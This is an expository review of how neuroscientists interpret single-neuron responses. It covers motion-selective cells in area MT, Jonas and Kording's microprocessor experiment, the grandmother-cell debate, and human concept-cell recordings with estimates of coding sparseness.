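A recording can show which stimulus a cell responded to most, but the experimenter still has to decide which property of that stimulus to call the cell's preferred feature. In 1972, Charles Gross and colleagues described a cell in a macaque's temporal lobe that responded best to a cut-out silhouette of a monkey's hand. Mollon pointed out that the silhouette looked a lot like the regular gratings that strongly excite cells in the primary visual cortex. "Hand" and "row of parallel bars" both describe the silhouette, and we can't tell from the firing rate alone which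 description explains the cell's response.

Researchers can't test every stimulus, so a neuron may also respond to some they haven't tried. A 1971 study of squirrel monkeys reported that some cells in the auditory cortex responded to only one class of the monkeys' calls. A more thorough study two years later found that more than one class usually excited a given cell. Edgar Walker and others have used computers to search for the image that most excites a neuron. These searches cover far more images than a person could, but they use a model fitted to the neuron's past responses, so they may miss an image if the model mispredicts the neuron's response to it.

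Suppose, though, that an experimenter really has found the best stimulus. Later cells still receive only spikes, and many different stimuli can evoke the same number. Mollon notes that a single cell may require a bar with a particular position, orientation, colour and direction of movement. Two properties are enough to cause trouble. Imagine a cell whose firing rate depends on the direction in which a pattern moves and on its contrast, c, which runs from 0 to 1:

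rate = 5 + 60 × c × d

Here d is 1 for upward movement, 0.5 for sideways and 0.25 for downward. The table gives the cell's rate in spikes per second.

| Direction | Contrast 0.2 | Contrast 0.4 | Contrast 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 17 | 29 | 53 |
| Sideways | 11 | 17 | 29 |
| Down | 8 | 11 | 17 |

At every contrast the cell responds most to upward movement, so an experimenter would call it an upward-motion detector. But a rate of 17 could come from faint upward movement, medium sideways movement or strong downward movement. Real cells have the same ambiguity. Barlow showed recordings from a rabbit ganglion cell that kept its preferred direction over a very wide range of light levels but fired more strongly against brighter backgrounds.

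A second cell can remove the ambiguity. If it follows the same rule but responds most to downward movement, its rates in those three cases are 8, 17 and 53. A later cell can tell the directions apart, and so detect upward movement, by comparing the two cells' rates, even though neither rate is enough alone.

The motion after-effect is indirect evidence that the brain makes comparisons like this. After someone has watched movement to the left for a while, a stationary scene seems to drift to the right. In 1894 the physiologist Sigmund Exner suggested that prolonged stimulation tires the cells for leftward movement, so that the resting activity of the cells for rightward movement outweighs theirs. Mollon accepts the general idea but lists facts that it doesn't easily explain. For example, people who watch a rotating spiral for 15 minutes can still have a weak after-effect the next day.

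### Changing a monkey's judgement

A more direct way to find out how later cells use a neuron's firing is to change the firing and see what the animal does. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments on area MT, a region of the monkey's visual cortex. More than 90% of the neurons there are selective for direction of movement, and neighbouring neurons mostly share a preferred direction.

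Monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest moved at random. Each monkey then reported the direction by looking towards one of two lights, and got a drink if it was right. The task was very hard when few dots moved together.

The experimenters first destroyed a small part of MT, which made the monkey three to eight times worse at judging motion in the opposite half of its visual field. It could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. This showed that MT matters for judging motion, but not how. Newsome and colleagues acknowledged that MT might only have supplied general stimulation to another area where the real direction signals were.

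They therefore recorded from MT neurons during the task to check whether the neurons carried enough information about direction. They compared each neuron's spike counts with those of an imaginary "antineuron", identical except that it preferred the opposite direction, and chose the preferred direction of whichever had the higher count. For 76% of the 60 neurons, this rule needed between half and twice as many dots moving together as the monkey did to reach the experimenters' standard of 82% correct. For one neuron, the rule needed 4.4% of the dots to move together, while the monkey needed 6.1%.

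Even so, later cells might not have used this information. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tested this in an experiment published in 1990. On a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current of 10 microamperes through the electrode, at 200 pulses per second, while the dots were visible. They expected the current to directly excite only neurons within about 85 micrometres of the tip. If later cells use these neurons' firing as a signal of, say, upward movement, the current should make the monkey report upward movement more often.

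They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites, shifting them towards the neurons' preferred direction at 29. If the current had only confused the monkeys, with shifts equally likely either way, a result this lopsided would occur about three times in 100 million. In one example, the shift was as large as if an additional 7.7% of the dots had moved in the preferred direction, and in another, 20.1%.

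In one electrode penetration the preferred direction reversed abruptly, and stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. Stimulation had little or no effect when the dots lay outside the stimulated neurons' receptive field. The monkeys therefore used the extra firing as a sign of movement in a certain direction at a certain place. *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions* (Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen, 2003) later showed that such stimulation also changes how quickly monkeys decide.

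This is good evidence for the premise that recordings leave open. But it applies only to groups of neurons, since the current excited many cells at once, and to one task, which the experimenters had adjusted to suit the neurons. They found no significant effect at 32 of the 62 sites. A monkey whose entire MT in one hemisphere had been destroyed also partly recovered, so other pathways can support judgements of motion too.

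The label "motion detector" also doesn't specify which motion the cells detect. In *Dissociation of Neuronal and Psychophysical Responses to Local and Global Motion*, Hedges, Gartshteyn and colleagues (2011) used displays in which small elements moved one way while the pattern as a whole moved another. MT neurons responded only to the local movement. People who watched similar displays saw the overall movement and had trouble judging the local movement.

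### Recording from a microprocessor

Researchers who study a brain can't check their conclusions against a full account of how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, that reproduced the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. They treated starting up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

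For the tuning analysis, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some had a single-peaked curve like that of an orientation-selective neuron. But they knew from the chip's design that none of the five examples they showed had a direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because the transistors were more active at some stages of the game than at others.

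They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others were necessary for exactly two games and 186 for only one. The transistors that only one game needed belong to simple circuits such as adders, which combine two numbers. It would be misleading to call any of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors", because a game fails without them only when its program happens to need that circuit.

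A technique that summarises the activity of all the chip's transistors with six signals picked out the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. An analysis of which regions' activity predicts activity in other regions found some of the true connections but missed others. But none of the methods revealed that the chip works by fetching an instruction, decoding it, and sending numbers through registers and adders.

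The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) reports that *The Economist* concluded neuroscience's toolkit was "faulty". The main defence of the methods is that brains differ from chips. Jonas and Kording concede that tuning curves may be more informative in a brain, where specialised areas contain cells with related functions, though they suspect this specialisation is partly an illusion. They also argue that the chip should have been easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and no limits on what an experimenter can measure.

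The Stanford commentary *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* questions whether methods for studying the brain should be judged by whether they find a chip's hierarchy of modules, since nobody knows whether the brain has a similar hierarchy. If it doesn't, a method that fails this test might still reveal what there is to find in a brain. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, by contrast, treats the chip result as a sobering example of how hard it is to explain behaviour by examining the parts that produce it.

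Another defence is that the chip experiment lacked much of what makes a good tuning experiment convincing. Pixel brightness was part of the chip's output, and it changed along with everything else in the game. In the MT experiments, researchers controlled the dots' movement and randomised the order of trials, so a neuron could not appear tuned to direction just because it fired more late in the session. They also stimulated the neurons and correctly predicted which way the monkeys' choices would shift. Jonas and Kording did force transistors on, but they checked only whether the game started, not whether switching on a "brightness" transistor made the next pixel brighter. From what they knew of the chip, they had little reason to expect that it would.

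This defence works for the best experiments, but many claims about feature detectors rest on tuning curves alone, which can be badly misleading, as the chip shows. Jonas and Kording agree that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They add that a better theory would also have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

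## Grandmother cells: the hypothesis and the arguments over it

If some neurons detect edges and others detect movement, neurons at a later stage might detect whole objects or even particular people. A grandmother cell would detect your own grandmother, however she appeared. On the rival view, many cells each respond somewhat to wrinkles, white hair or several different old women, and only the pattern across all of them identifies your grandmother.

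Neuroscience textbooks often mention grandmother cells only to contrast them with this rival view. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea to two scientists who came up with it independently a few years apart, one as a serious proposal and the other as a joke.

### Konorski's proposal and Lettvin's joke

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed the idea seriously in his 1967 book *Integrative Activity of the Brain*. He predicted that single neurons, which he called gnostic units, would respond to things such as faces, hands, emotional expressions and places. He also predicted that these units would cluster in "gnostic fields", and he mapped where the fields should be, placing the one for faces on the underside of the temporal lobe. He expected damage to a field to leave a person unable to recognise one category of things.

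Konorski combined three sets of findings. Hubel and Wiesel had found cells with increasingly specific requirements at successive stages of the visual system, and Konorski assumed that the series continued. Karl Pribram and Mortimer Mishkin had shown that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, low on the side of the brain, have trouble telling objects apart by sight. Konorski also knew from his own patients that brain damage can take away one type of recognition and spare others. Gross considers Konorski's map of these areas remarkably similar to the modern view. For at least ten years, though, almost everyone who cited the book did so for its ideas about learning.

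Jerome Lettvin, who had studied the frog's "bug perceivers", told the joke to his students at MIT in about 1969. A great but unknown neurosurgeon called Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether he shows her from behind, upside down or in a caricature. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy fondly remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday, but has no idea who cooked them. The surgeon then studies grandmother cells.

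In Lettvin's story, thousands of cells stand for one concept, and the surgeon has to remove them all. People now often take the hypothesis to mean that a single cell stands for your grandmother, so that you would forget her if it died. The story is less clear about whether the cells respond to an individual or a category. The surgeon identifies them by their response to "a mother", which sounds like a category, but Portnoy loses only the concept of his own mother and can still conceive of mothers in general. Researchers later confused the two in much the same way.

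### Pontifical, cardinal and gnostic cells

Three other names for highly specialised cells often come up in the same discussions. In 1890 the psychologist William James described a "pontifical" cell, to which consciousness is attached and which all the other cells influence. Each brain would have only one, and it would deal with everything. In 1940 Sherrington rejected the idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell".

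Barlow chose the name "cardinal cells" in 1972 because cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them. He thought a single cell could not capture everything about the sight of a grandmother.

Experts disagree about whether gnostic units differ from grandmother cells. Gross calls them virtually identical. Coltheart (2017), in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, says that a grandmother cell responds to one particular object, such as your own car, while a gnostic unit responds to every member of a category, such as all cars. This distinction is useful, but it may not be Konorski's. He assigned categories to whole fields in his list, so the units within a field could still have stood for individual members.

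### Face and hand cells

Gross and his colleagues at MIT were the first to report cells like those Konorski had predicted. Between 1969 and 1972 they described neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands or faces. Gross thinks they were ready to notice such cells because they knew Konorski's book, worked near Lettvin, and had heard people there talk about grandmother cells. Other laboratories began to confirm the findings about ten years later. Konorski saw the cells as support for his theory, and for some time they were the best evidence that grandmother cells existed.

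Most face cells, however, were not grandmother cells in the strict sense, which requires a cell to respond to only one face, whatever its size, orientation or colour. Even the most selective face cells usually fired for several faces, though more weakly for some than for others. Different cells were also sensitive to different aspects of a face, which suggests that they work together to identify it.

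Researchers also found little good evidence of cells for other things that matter to monkeys, such as fruit or tree branches. Gross thinks this is because monkeys need to tell individual faces apart more than individual examples of anything else, and because faces are unusually alike. If monkeys had needed to distinguish individual bananas, they would probably have groups of banana cells too. Some cells in the same area become very specific to arbitrary objects after training, and Gross thinks these might qualify as grandmother cells.

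### One recording, several verdicts

Suppose an experimenter records from a neuron in a woman's brain. The neuron fires once per second at rest. Photographs of her grandmother, from any angle and at any age, raise its rate to 20 spikes per second. Photographs of her grandmother's sister raise it to 6, and photographs of other elderly women raise it to 2. Her grandmother's spoken name has no effect. The experimenter then finds a second neuron that behaves exactly the same way.

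Whether the first neuron is a grandmother cell depends on the definition. The table takes one requirement at a time.

| A grandmother cell must... | Does this neuron qualify? |
|---|---|
| be the only cell for its concept | No, the second neuron does the same |
| be one of the cells for its concept | Yes |
| respond to an individual | Yes |
| respond to a category | No, other grandmothers barely affect it |
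| respond to pictures | Yes |
| respond through all the senses | No, the spoken name has no effect |
| respond to nothing else | No, the sister raises its rate to 6 |
| identify its concept without help from other cells | Yes, any rate above 10 means the grandmother |

The rows form four pairs of alternatives, and choosing one from each pair gives 16 possible definitions. The neuron satisfies only one of them, although nobody disputes its firing rates.

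All these definitions have had some support. Gross writes that grandmother cells were originally defined as responding through several senses, but that people came to use the term mostly for vision. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) counts cells for categories as grandmother cells, including "nest cells" in the mouse hippocampus, which fire when the mouse sees a nest or a bed. Coltheart would not count them. *A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) uses the definition in the last row of the table, under which a cell is local if its activity has "meaning and interpretation" on its own.

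Even the last "yes" is provisional, since an unknown cousin might also raise the rate to 20. Plaut and McClelland (2010) give a real example in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. In one study of monkeys, only one of 850 neurons responded strongly to just one of 27 faces, and it also responded weakly to another. That neuron may have been responding to a detail that no other face in the set had but that many faces outside the set share.

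### The standard objections

Critics often say that the brain has too few cells for the hypothesis to work. Doris Tsao, who studies face recognition in monkeys, said in an interview that there are 6 billion people on earth and obviously not 6 billion cells for recognising them. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who has defended grandmother cells for many years, answers in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the hypothesis only ever concerned familiar things. Someone who knows 10,000 people, with Lettvin's 18,000 cells for each, would need 180 million cells. That is well below the estimate of about 1 billion neurons that Plaut and McClelland cite for the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus. The objection therefore applies only to a version of the hypothesis in which the brain has cells for everyone you could possibly meet.

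Another objection is that brain cells die, yet people don't suddenly forget a relative. This objection is decisive if only one cell represents each relative, but weak if thousands do, as in Lettvin's story.

Grandmother cells also can't explain how we see things for the first time, because no cell could already be dedicated to a stranger's face. In 2017 Tsao and Le Chang reported that neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex respond to particular dimensions along which faces vary, and that about 200 cells together can specify a face. They concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers objects that the monkeys saw unfamiliar human faces, for which nobody expected grandmother cells. Bowers, Martin and Gale later made the same objection to the field in general in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. The objection is fair,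 but it implies that the brain needs some other code for new faces, so grandmother cells could exist alongside a distributed code but not replace it.

The last objection is that if your brain represented each person with separate cells that responded to nobody else, your grandmother would look no more like her sister than like a professional wrestler. This rules out such selective cells. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (Page, 2017) avoids the problem by requiring only that every familiar face has at least one unit that responds to it more than to any other face. The sister's unit can then respond fairly strongly to your grandmother and hardly at all to the wrestler.

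The hypothesis therefore survives all four objections if it assigns many cells to each person, covers only familiar people, and lets each cell respond weakly to other people. But this version is very hard to distinguish from its rival by recording from cells, because in both theories each face excites many cells and each cell responds to many faces.

Page's own analysis shows how hard it is to tell local and distributed codes apart. In 1996 Larry Abbott, Edmund Rolls and Martin Tovee recorded from 14 face-selective neurons in monkeys. They could identify which of about ten faces a monkey had seen from the firing of two or three cells, and which of about 100 from 11 to 13 cells. They argued that the number of identifiable faces would grow this fast with the number of cells only if the code were distributed. Page replied that a great-aunt's cell also helps to distinguish a grandmother from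 a wrestler, so every extra cell adds information about every face. He reproduced the pattern in a simulated network that he knew to be local. His result undermines their argument against local codes but is not evidence for local codes, because his model and theirs predict the same recordings.

### Letters, tulips and toast

Bowers had tried to get around this difficulty in 2009 by arguing that what matters is whether a neuron "codes for" more than one thing, not how many things it responds to. Plaut and McClelland complain that he never defined "codes for". They suggest that he was really talking about where the brain stores its knowledge, and they use a well-known model of reading to explain the difference.

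The model has a layer of units for letters in particular positions and, above it, a layer with one unit per word. The input "time" activates four letter units, each of which also takes part in many other words. The letter layer is therefore local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, so calling a layer "local" makes sense only if we say what it is local for. But the model's knowledge that "time" is a word lies only in the connections of one word unit, and removing that unit removes the knowledge. If this is what Bowers means by coding, recordings alone can't show whether coding is local or distributed, because either kind of knowledge can produce a pattern of activity over many cells.

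Plaut and McClelland's main objection concerns what counts as one thing. A grandmother is an easy case, but people constantly recognise things they have never seen before and will never see again, such as a passing car. Their example is the slice of toast that Bowers ate on the morning of 28 February 2009. He can't have had a cell for that slice, so he must have recognised it with a cell for toast in general. But toast varies in its bread, browning and toppings. However the theory defines each cell's category, some differences within a category will matter in some situations. If each slice did leave its own cell behind, many of those cells would have to work together to recognise the next slice, and the code would no longer be local.

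Bowers replied with another of their examples, a tulip on McClelland's dining table. He argued that McClelland needs a cell for that tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and activity at earlier stages of vision accounts for how this tulip looks. This makes the hypothesis easier to test, because one can check whether McClelland can pick out his tulip. But it also means that patterns across many cells represent the differences between individual tulips, which is how Plaut and McClelland explain recognition in general. Coltheart made the simpler objection that Bowers counts your grandmother among "familiar categories" when she is not a category.

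### Whether grandmother cells do anything

Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective cells exist, but doubt that they help us recognise anything. They imagine a machine that takes a customer's medical measurements and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. It also has a lamp that turns red for pie, green for salad and so on. The lamp always matches the food, but the machine would serve the same meals without it. A grandmother cell might likewise fire whenever you see your grandmother, but not help you recognise her.

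Their main evidence comes from monkeys that had learned to tell pictures of trees from other pictures. Researchers recorded from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, and a computer program used the recordings to work out whether a monkey had seen a tree. It was right 83% of the time on average. The program did about as well without the 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to other things, but much worse without a group of 49 neurons that responded to both but more strongly to one.

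This shows that the program could manage without the selective cells. It doesn't show that the monkeys could, because the researchers removed the cells only from the data set. The 57 neurons were also poor candidates for grandmother cells, since none responded to every picture in its preferred category. A "tree cell" that fired for all trees and nothing else would have been very useful to the program.

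Thomas and French also argue that if grandmother cells mattered, some patients with brain damage should be unable to recognise just one person. They know of no such case. A review of 79 patients found that most had lost a broad category, such as living things. Grandmother cells could be too scattered for one injury to destroy them all, but Thomas and French think this unlikely because neighbouring cells in the cortex usually respond to similar things. However, if the cells for similar faces lie side by side, an injury that destroys all the cells for your grandmother will probably destroy those for her sister too. The lack of such patients is therefore only weak evidence against grandmother cells.

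A better test would be to stimulate or silence the cells and see whether recognition changes, as Salzman and his colleagues did with motion-selective neurons in area MT. Thomas and French cite no such experiment on grandmother cells, so their doubt is reasonable, but they haven't shown that the cells play no part in recognition. They think it most likely that grandmother cells do send signals onwards, but that many less selective cells do too, and that these are enough for recognition on their own.

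### Was the term a failure?

The philosopher and historian of science Ann-Sophie Barwich says in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019) that "grandmother cell" began as a metaphor and that researchers never turned it into a technical term. They didn't settle whether the cells respond only to sight, whether they stand for individuals or categories, or which features would make them respond to someone not seen for decades. Neuroscientists therefore never disproved the idea and mostly forgot about it. It had lasted partly because they had nothing better. Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1979 that they doubted such cells existed, "but we have no good alternative to offer".

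Barwich thinks the vague term did harm by hiding the differences between explanations. A cell can become selective by learning which things go together, yet any very selective cell seemed to support the theory that signals converge, stage by stage, on cells for whole objects. She thinks learning better explains human "concept cells", such as the famous one that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. On her account these cells belong to a sparse code, in which a small group of cells is active for each item and each cell can respond to several related items.

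Roy (2020), in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, replies that concept cells are grandmother cells. He reasons that both are selective, abstract and meaningful, and both respond to the same thing through different senses, so any argument against one applies to the other. He adds that a cell that responds through several senses must have learned to associate them, so Barwich can't use associative learning to separate the two. He also argues that a cell with a meaning of its own can't be part of a population code, because by definition no single cell's activity in such a code has a meaning.

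Roy is right about learning, because the usual definitions describe what a grandmother cell responds to, not how it came to do so. Barwich also separates Konorski's gnostic units from the theory of stage-by-stage convergence, although according to Gross, Konorski developed them by extending Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. But the model of reading is a counterexample to Roy's last argument. Its unit for "t" in first position has a clear meaning of its own but is also one of the four units that together represent "time".

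The exchange supports Barwich's complaint about vagueness. She and Roy discuss the same published recordings but reach opposite conclusions about grandmother cells, largely because they define the term differently.

Her criticism applies much less to Konorski. He predicted where in the brain the cells would be and what would happen to people who lost them, so others could look for the cells and possibly prove him wrong. Gross's laboratory did find some of them. The joke may also have helped a little, since Gross lists the talk about grandmother cells among the things that prepared his group for the discovery. But Konorski's book, unlike that talk, showed them which part of the brain to record from.

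## Concept cells in the human brain

Concept cells, the human neurons that Barwich and Roy disagreed about, respond to one person, place or thing in very different pictures, and sometimes to its name as well. Researchers can look for them only in people who already have electrodes in their brains, usually patients with epilepsy that drugs can't control. Surgeons leave the electrodes in for a week or more to find out where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips record spikes. Doctors decide where to put the electrodes for medical reasons alone, and they often choose the medial temporal lobe.

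### The 2005 recordings

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues published the best-known recordings of this kind in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They had earlier come across a unit that responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton. In the 2005 paper, they looked for such responses systematically in 21 sessions with eight patients.

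In a screening session, usually early in the morning, a patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second, in random order. To stay attentive, the patient pressed a key to report whether each picture showed a face. The researchers worked out which pictures had triggered a response, then ran a testing session as soon as they could, because recording conditions can change within hours. This time they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had triggered a response.

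They recorded 993 units, groups of spikes that their sorting software had separated. Only 343 looked like single neurons, and the other 650 were "multi-units", which may combine several. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared was at least two and was more than five standard deviations above the average before the pictures. This test is strict, so a unit that failed it may still have responded weakly. In the testing sessions, 132 units passed the test for at least one picture, and on average these units responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

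The most famous unit was in one patient's left hippocampus. It responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including those that showed her with the actor Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry". It didn't respond to other people dressed as Catwoman.

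The researchers tested whether a unit responded to a person rather than to one photograph. They set a threshold for the number of spikes and calculated the share of that person's pictures that exceeded it (the hit rate) and the share of all other pictures that did (the false-positive rate). Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting one rate against the other gives an ROC curve. The area under it is the probability that a random picture of the person evokes more spikes than a random picture of something else, with ties counting as half. If three pictures of an actress evoke 5, 4 and 2 spikes, and four other pictures evoke 3, 0, 0 and 0, the actress's picture evokes more spikes in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the area is 0.92. A unit whose response didn't depend on identity would score about 0.5.

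The researchers repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures and called a unit invariant only if the real person's area was larger than the area for every random set. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed. Thirty-eight of these responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food.

This test rules out luck, but a unit that responded to a certain hairstyle could also pass it. The researchers tried to prevent this by varying clothing, size and viewpoint. Written names are better evidence, since a name looks nothing like a face, but only eight of the 132 units responded to both a person and that person's name. One multi-unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to pictures of a Baha'i temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the researchers counted the two as one landmark. The responses matched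 what the patient believed, but the two buildings presumably also look alike, since the patient confused them.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells, for three reasons. Some units responded to more than one person or thing, including eight of the 51 invariant ones. The researchers could test only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. They also took only about half an hour to find pictures that triggered responses, which would be very unlikely if each cell responded to just one thing. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) supports this caution, reporting that a cell that responded to Aniston also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*.

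Concept cells are probably not necessary for recognising people either. Patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive pictures normally, but the best-known of them, H.M., could no longer form new memories. Concept cells may respond during recognition without contributing to it, like the lamp on Thomas and French's food machine, even if memory depends on them.

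### How many concepts per cell?

The third reason can be quantified. Suppose each cell responds to exactly one of 20,000 concepts, a mid-range estimate of how many objects an adult can recognise. The chance that 94 pictures include a given cell's concept is then 94/20,000, or about 0.5%. About five of the 993 units should have responded, but 132 did.

The comparison is only rough, because the 132 come from the testing sessions, where the researchers used people and things that had already triggered responses. Screening sessions avoid this problem, and in later screening data, 175 of 1,194 hippocampal units responded to at least one of about 97 pictures, whereas the same calculation predicts about six. But the pictures mostly showed famous or familiar things, which may activate more cells than the average concept does.

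Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked in the opposite direction in 2006. They used the recordings to estimate a, the fraction of all stimuli to which a neuron responds. If a neuron responds to k of S pictures, and every value of a seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability density for a is

p(a | k) = (S + 1) × C(S, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)ˢ⁻ᵏ

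where C(S, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from S. A single neuron is not much help. If it responds to one of 100 pictures, the curve peaks at 1%, even if the neuron is a true grandmother cell for one thing in 20,000 and the researchers were lucky enough to show that thing. Waydo and colleagues therefore derived a similar curve for whole sessions and averaged it over 34 of them, with 1,425 units from 11 patients.

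Their best estimate of a was 0.54%, with a likely range of 0.2 to 1%. This implies a sparse code, but far from one concept per cell. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them, and each thing would activate about 5 million of the roughly one billion neurons in the region.

The estimate more than doubles, to 1.2%, with a threshold of three standard deviations instead of five. It may also be too high, because an electrode has perhaps 120 to 140 neurons within range but usually picks up only one to five, and the silent ones may respond to even fewer things. Waydo and colleagues also considered that the cells might signal that something is familiar or recent, in which case each cell might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking. The figure of 50 to 150 therefore depends on an assumption about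 what the cells do, as well as on the recordings.

### One kind of cell or two?

Waydo and colleagues also assumed that every neuron has the same value of a. Their data don't fit this well, because a few units accounted for more of the responses than any single value allows. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If a were 0.54%, about 16 units should have responded, but only about eight did. If a were 0.23%, the number of units would be right, but only about eight pictures should have triggered a response, and 16 did.

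In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, the physicists Collins and Jin fit the 2005 data with two populations of neurons. About 5% of the neurons respond to 4% of pictures, and the rest respond to only about one picture in 4,000. After allowing for silent cells, they calculated that the larger population could cover 100,000 categories with one category per cell. Most cells in the region could therefore be grandmother cells, and researchers would miss nearly all of them because they hardly ever fire.

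They also had a theoretical reason to expect two populations, since a brain with grandmother cells for familiar people would still need a distributed code for new faces. Collins and Jin dispute the usual objection that separate cells for each familiar person waste neurons. They argue that knowledge about a person has to be stored in synapses, the connections between neurons, at roughly one bit per synapse. If that knowledge takes 10,000 bits, it needs about as many synapses as one neuron has, so giving each person a cell requires almost no extra neurons.

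In their fit, however, they mistakenly treated the 51 invariant units as units that had responded to just one picture in the screening session. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had identified these units in the testing sessions by their responses to several pictures of the same thing. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, redid the analysis with the later screening data, which gave the number of pictures each unit had responded to. The table compares the counts for the hippocampus with each model's predictions from its fitted values.

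| Pictures a unit responded to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units recorded | 1,019 | 113 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| Predicted if all units respond to 0.26% of pictures | 928 | 235 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted if 6% respond to 2.6% and the rest to 0.1% | 1,024 | 113 | 23 | 16 | 18 |

The second model is clearly better, so Waydo's average describes hardly any actual cell. That doesn't prove that the hippocampus contains two types of cell. Magyar and Collins call the model a useful approximation, and suggest that different cells might have responded if the patients had heard tunes instead of seeing pictures. The model also fits poorly in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area.

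Grandmother cells don't follow from it either. If people recognise 20,000 things, a cell that responds to 0.1% of them responds to 20. Magyar and Collins think that people have far more concepts than that, perhaps a million, which makes the number per cell even larger. But they point out that one picture may bring several concepts to mind:

fraction of stimuli = (concepts activated at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts

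A picture of Aniston might activate a cell for *Friends*, or for an evening spent watching it. If each picture activated 20 related concepts, a cell that responded to 20 things in 20,000 could still stand for just one. We can't distinguish that cell from one that stands for all 20 by counting responses, because the count gives only the number of concepts a cell stands for multiplied by the number each picture activates.

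### All or nothing

Six showings are too few to tell whether a cell responds equally to two pictures of the same person. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, therefore showed each stimulus 30 times. The stimuli for each person were three pictures, the written name and the name spoken by a computer. Of 450 units in six patients, 35 responded. The table shows how often a unit's responses to two stimuli for the same person differed significantly, counting only pairs in which both stimuli triggered a response.

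| Pair of stimuli | Different strength | Different timing |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| Picture and written name | 35% | 44% |
| Picture and spoken name | 37% | 55% |

Rey and colleagues describe the code as nearly binary, meaning that a cell either responds fully or stays at its resting level. In the cortex's visual areas, by contrast, responses usually change gradually as a face turns or its features change. The study could have missed small differences between responses, but a computer program predicting from a unit's spikes which picture the patient had seen did better than chance for only seven of the 35 units.

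Seven units also responded to more than one person. In an earlier data set from the same group, when a cell responded to two different pictures, often of associated people, the strength of its response differed in only 14% of cases. The response of one such cell therefore doesn't show which of the two people is present. The group estimates that about 80% of the neurons that respond to one picture of Bill Clinton also respond to another, about 40% respond to his written name, 4% to Hillary Clinton and fewer than 1% to the footballer Lionel Messi. So even if each cell is nearly all-or-nothing, the response of the whole population of cells is graded and reflects how closely two things are related.

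### The same person in another story

Neurons in a rat's hippocampus often change their responses when the rat's surroundings or task change. If concept cells did the same, a "Jennifer Aniston cell" would respond to something like "Jennifer Aniston in this setting". Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with four short stories per session, two about each of two people. In one story, the patient spots the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. A few sessions used two places instead, with different people in each story. Patients learned the stories and then retold them from memory.

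Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one person or place than to the other while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 also responded differently to the two stories about the same person. During recall, none did. A program using the activity of all the units in a session correctly identified the person in a story about 84% of the time, but identified the story only 46% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The lack of a significant difference does not show that two responses are alike, so the researchers also tested for equivalence. At least 95% of the comparisons without a significant difference passed.

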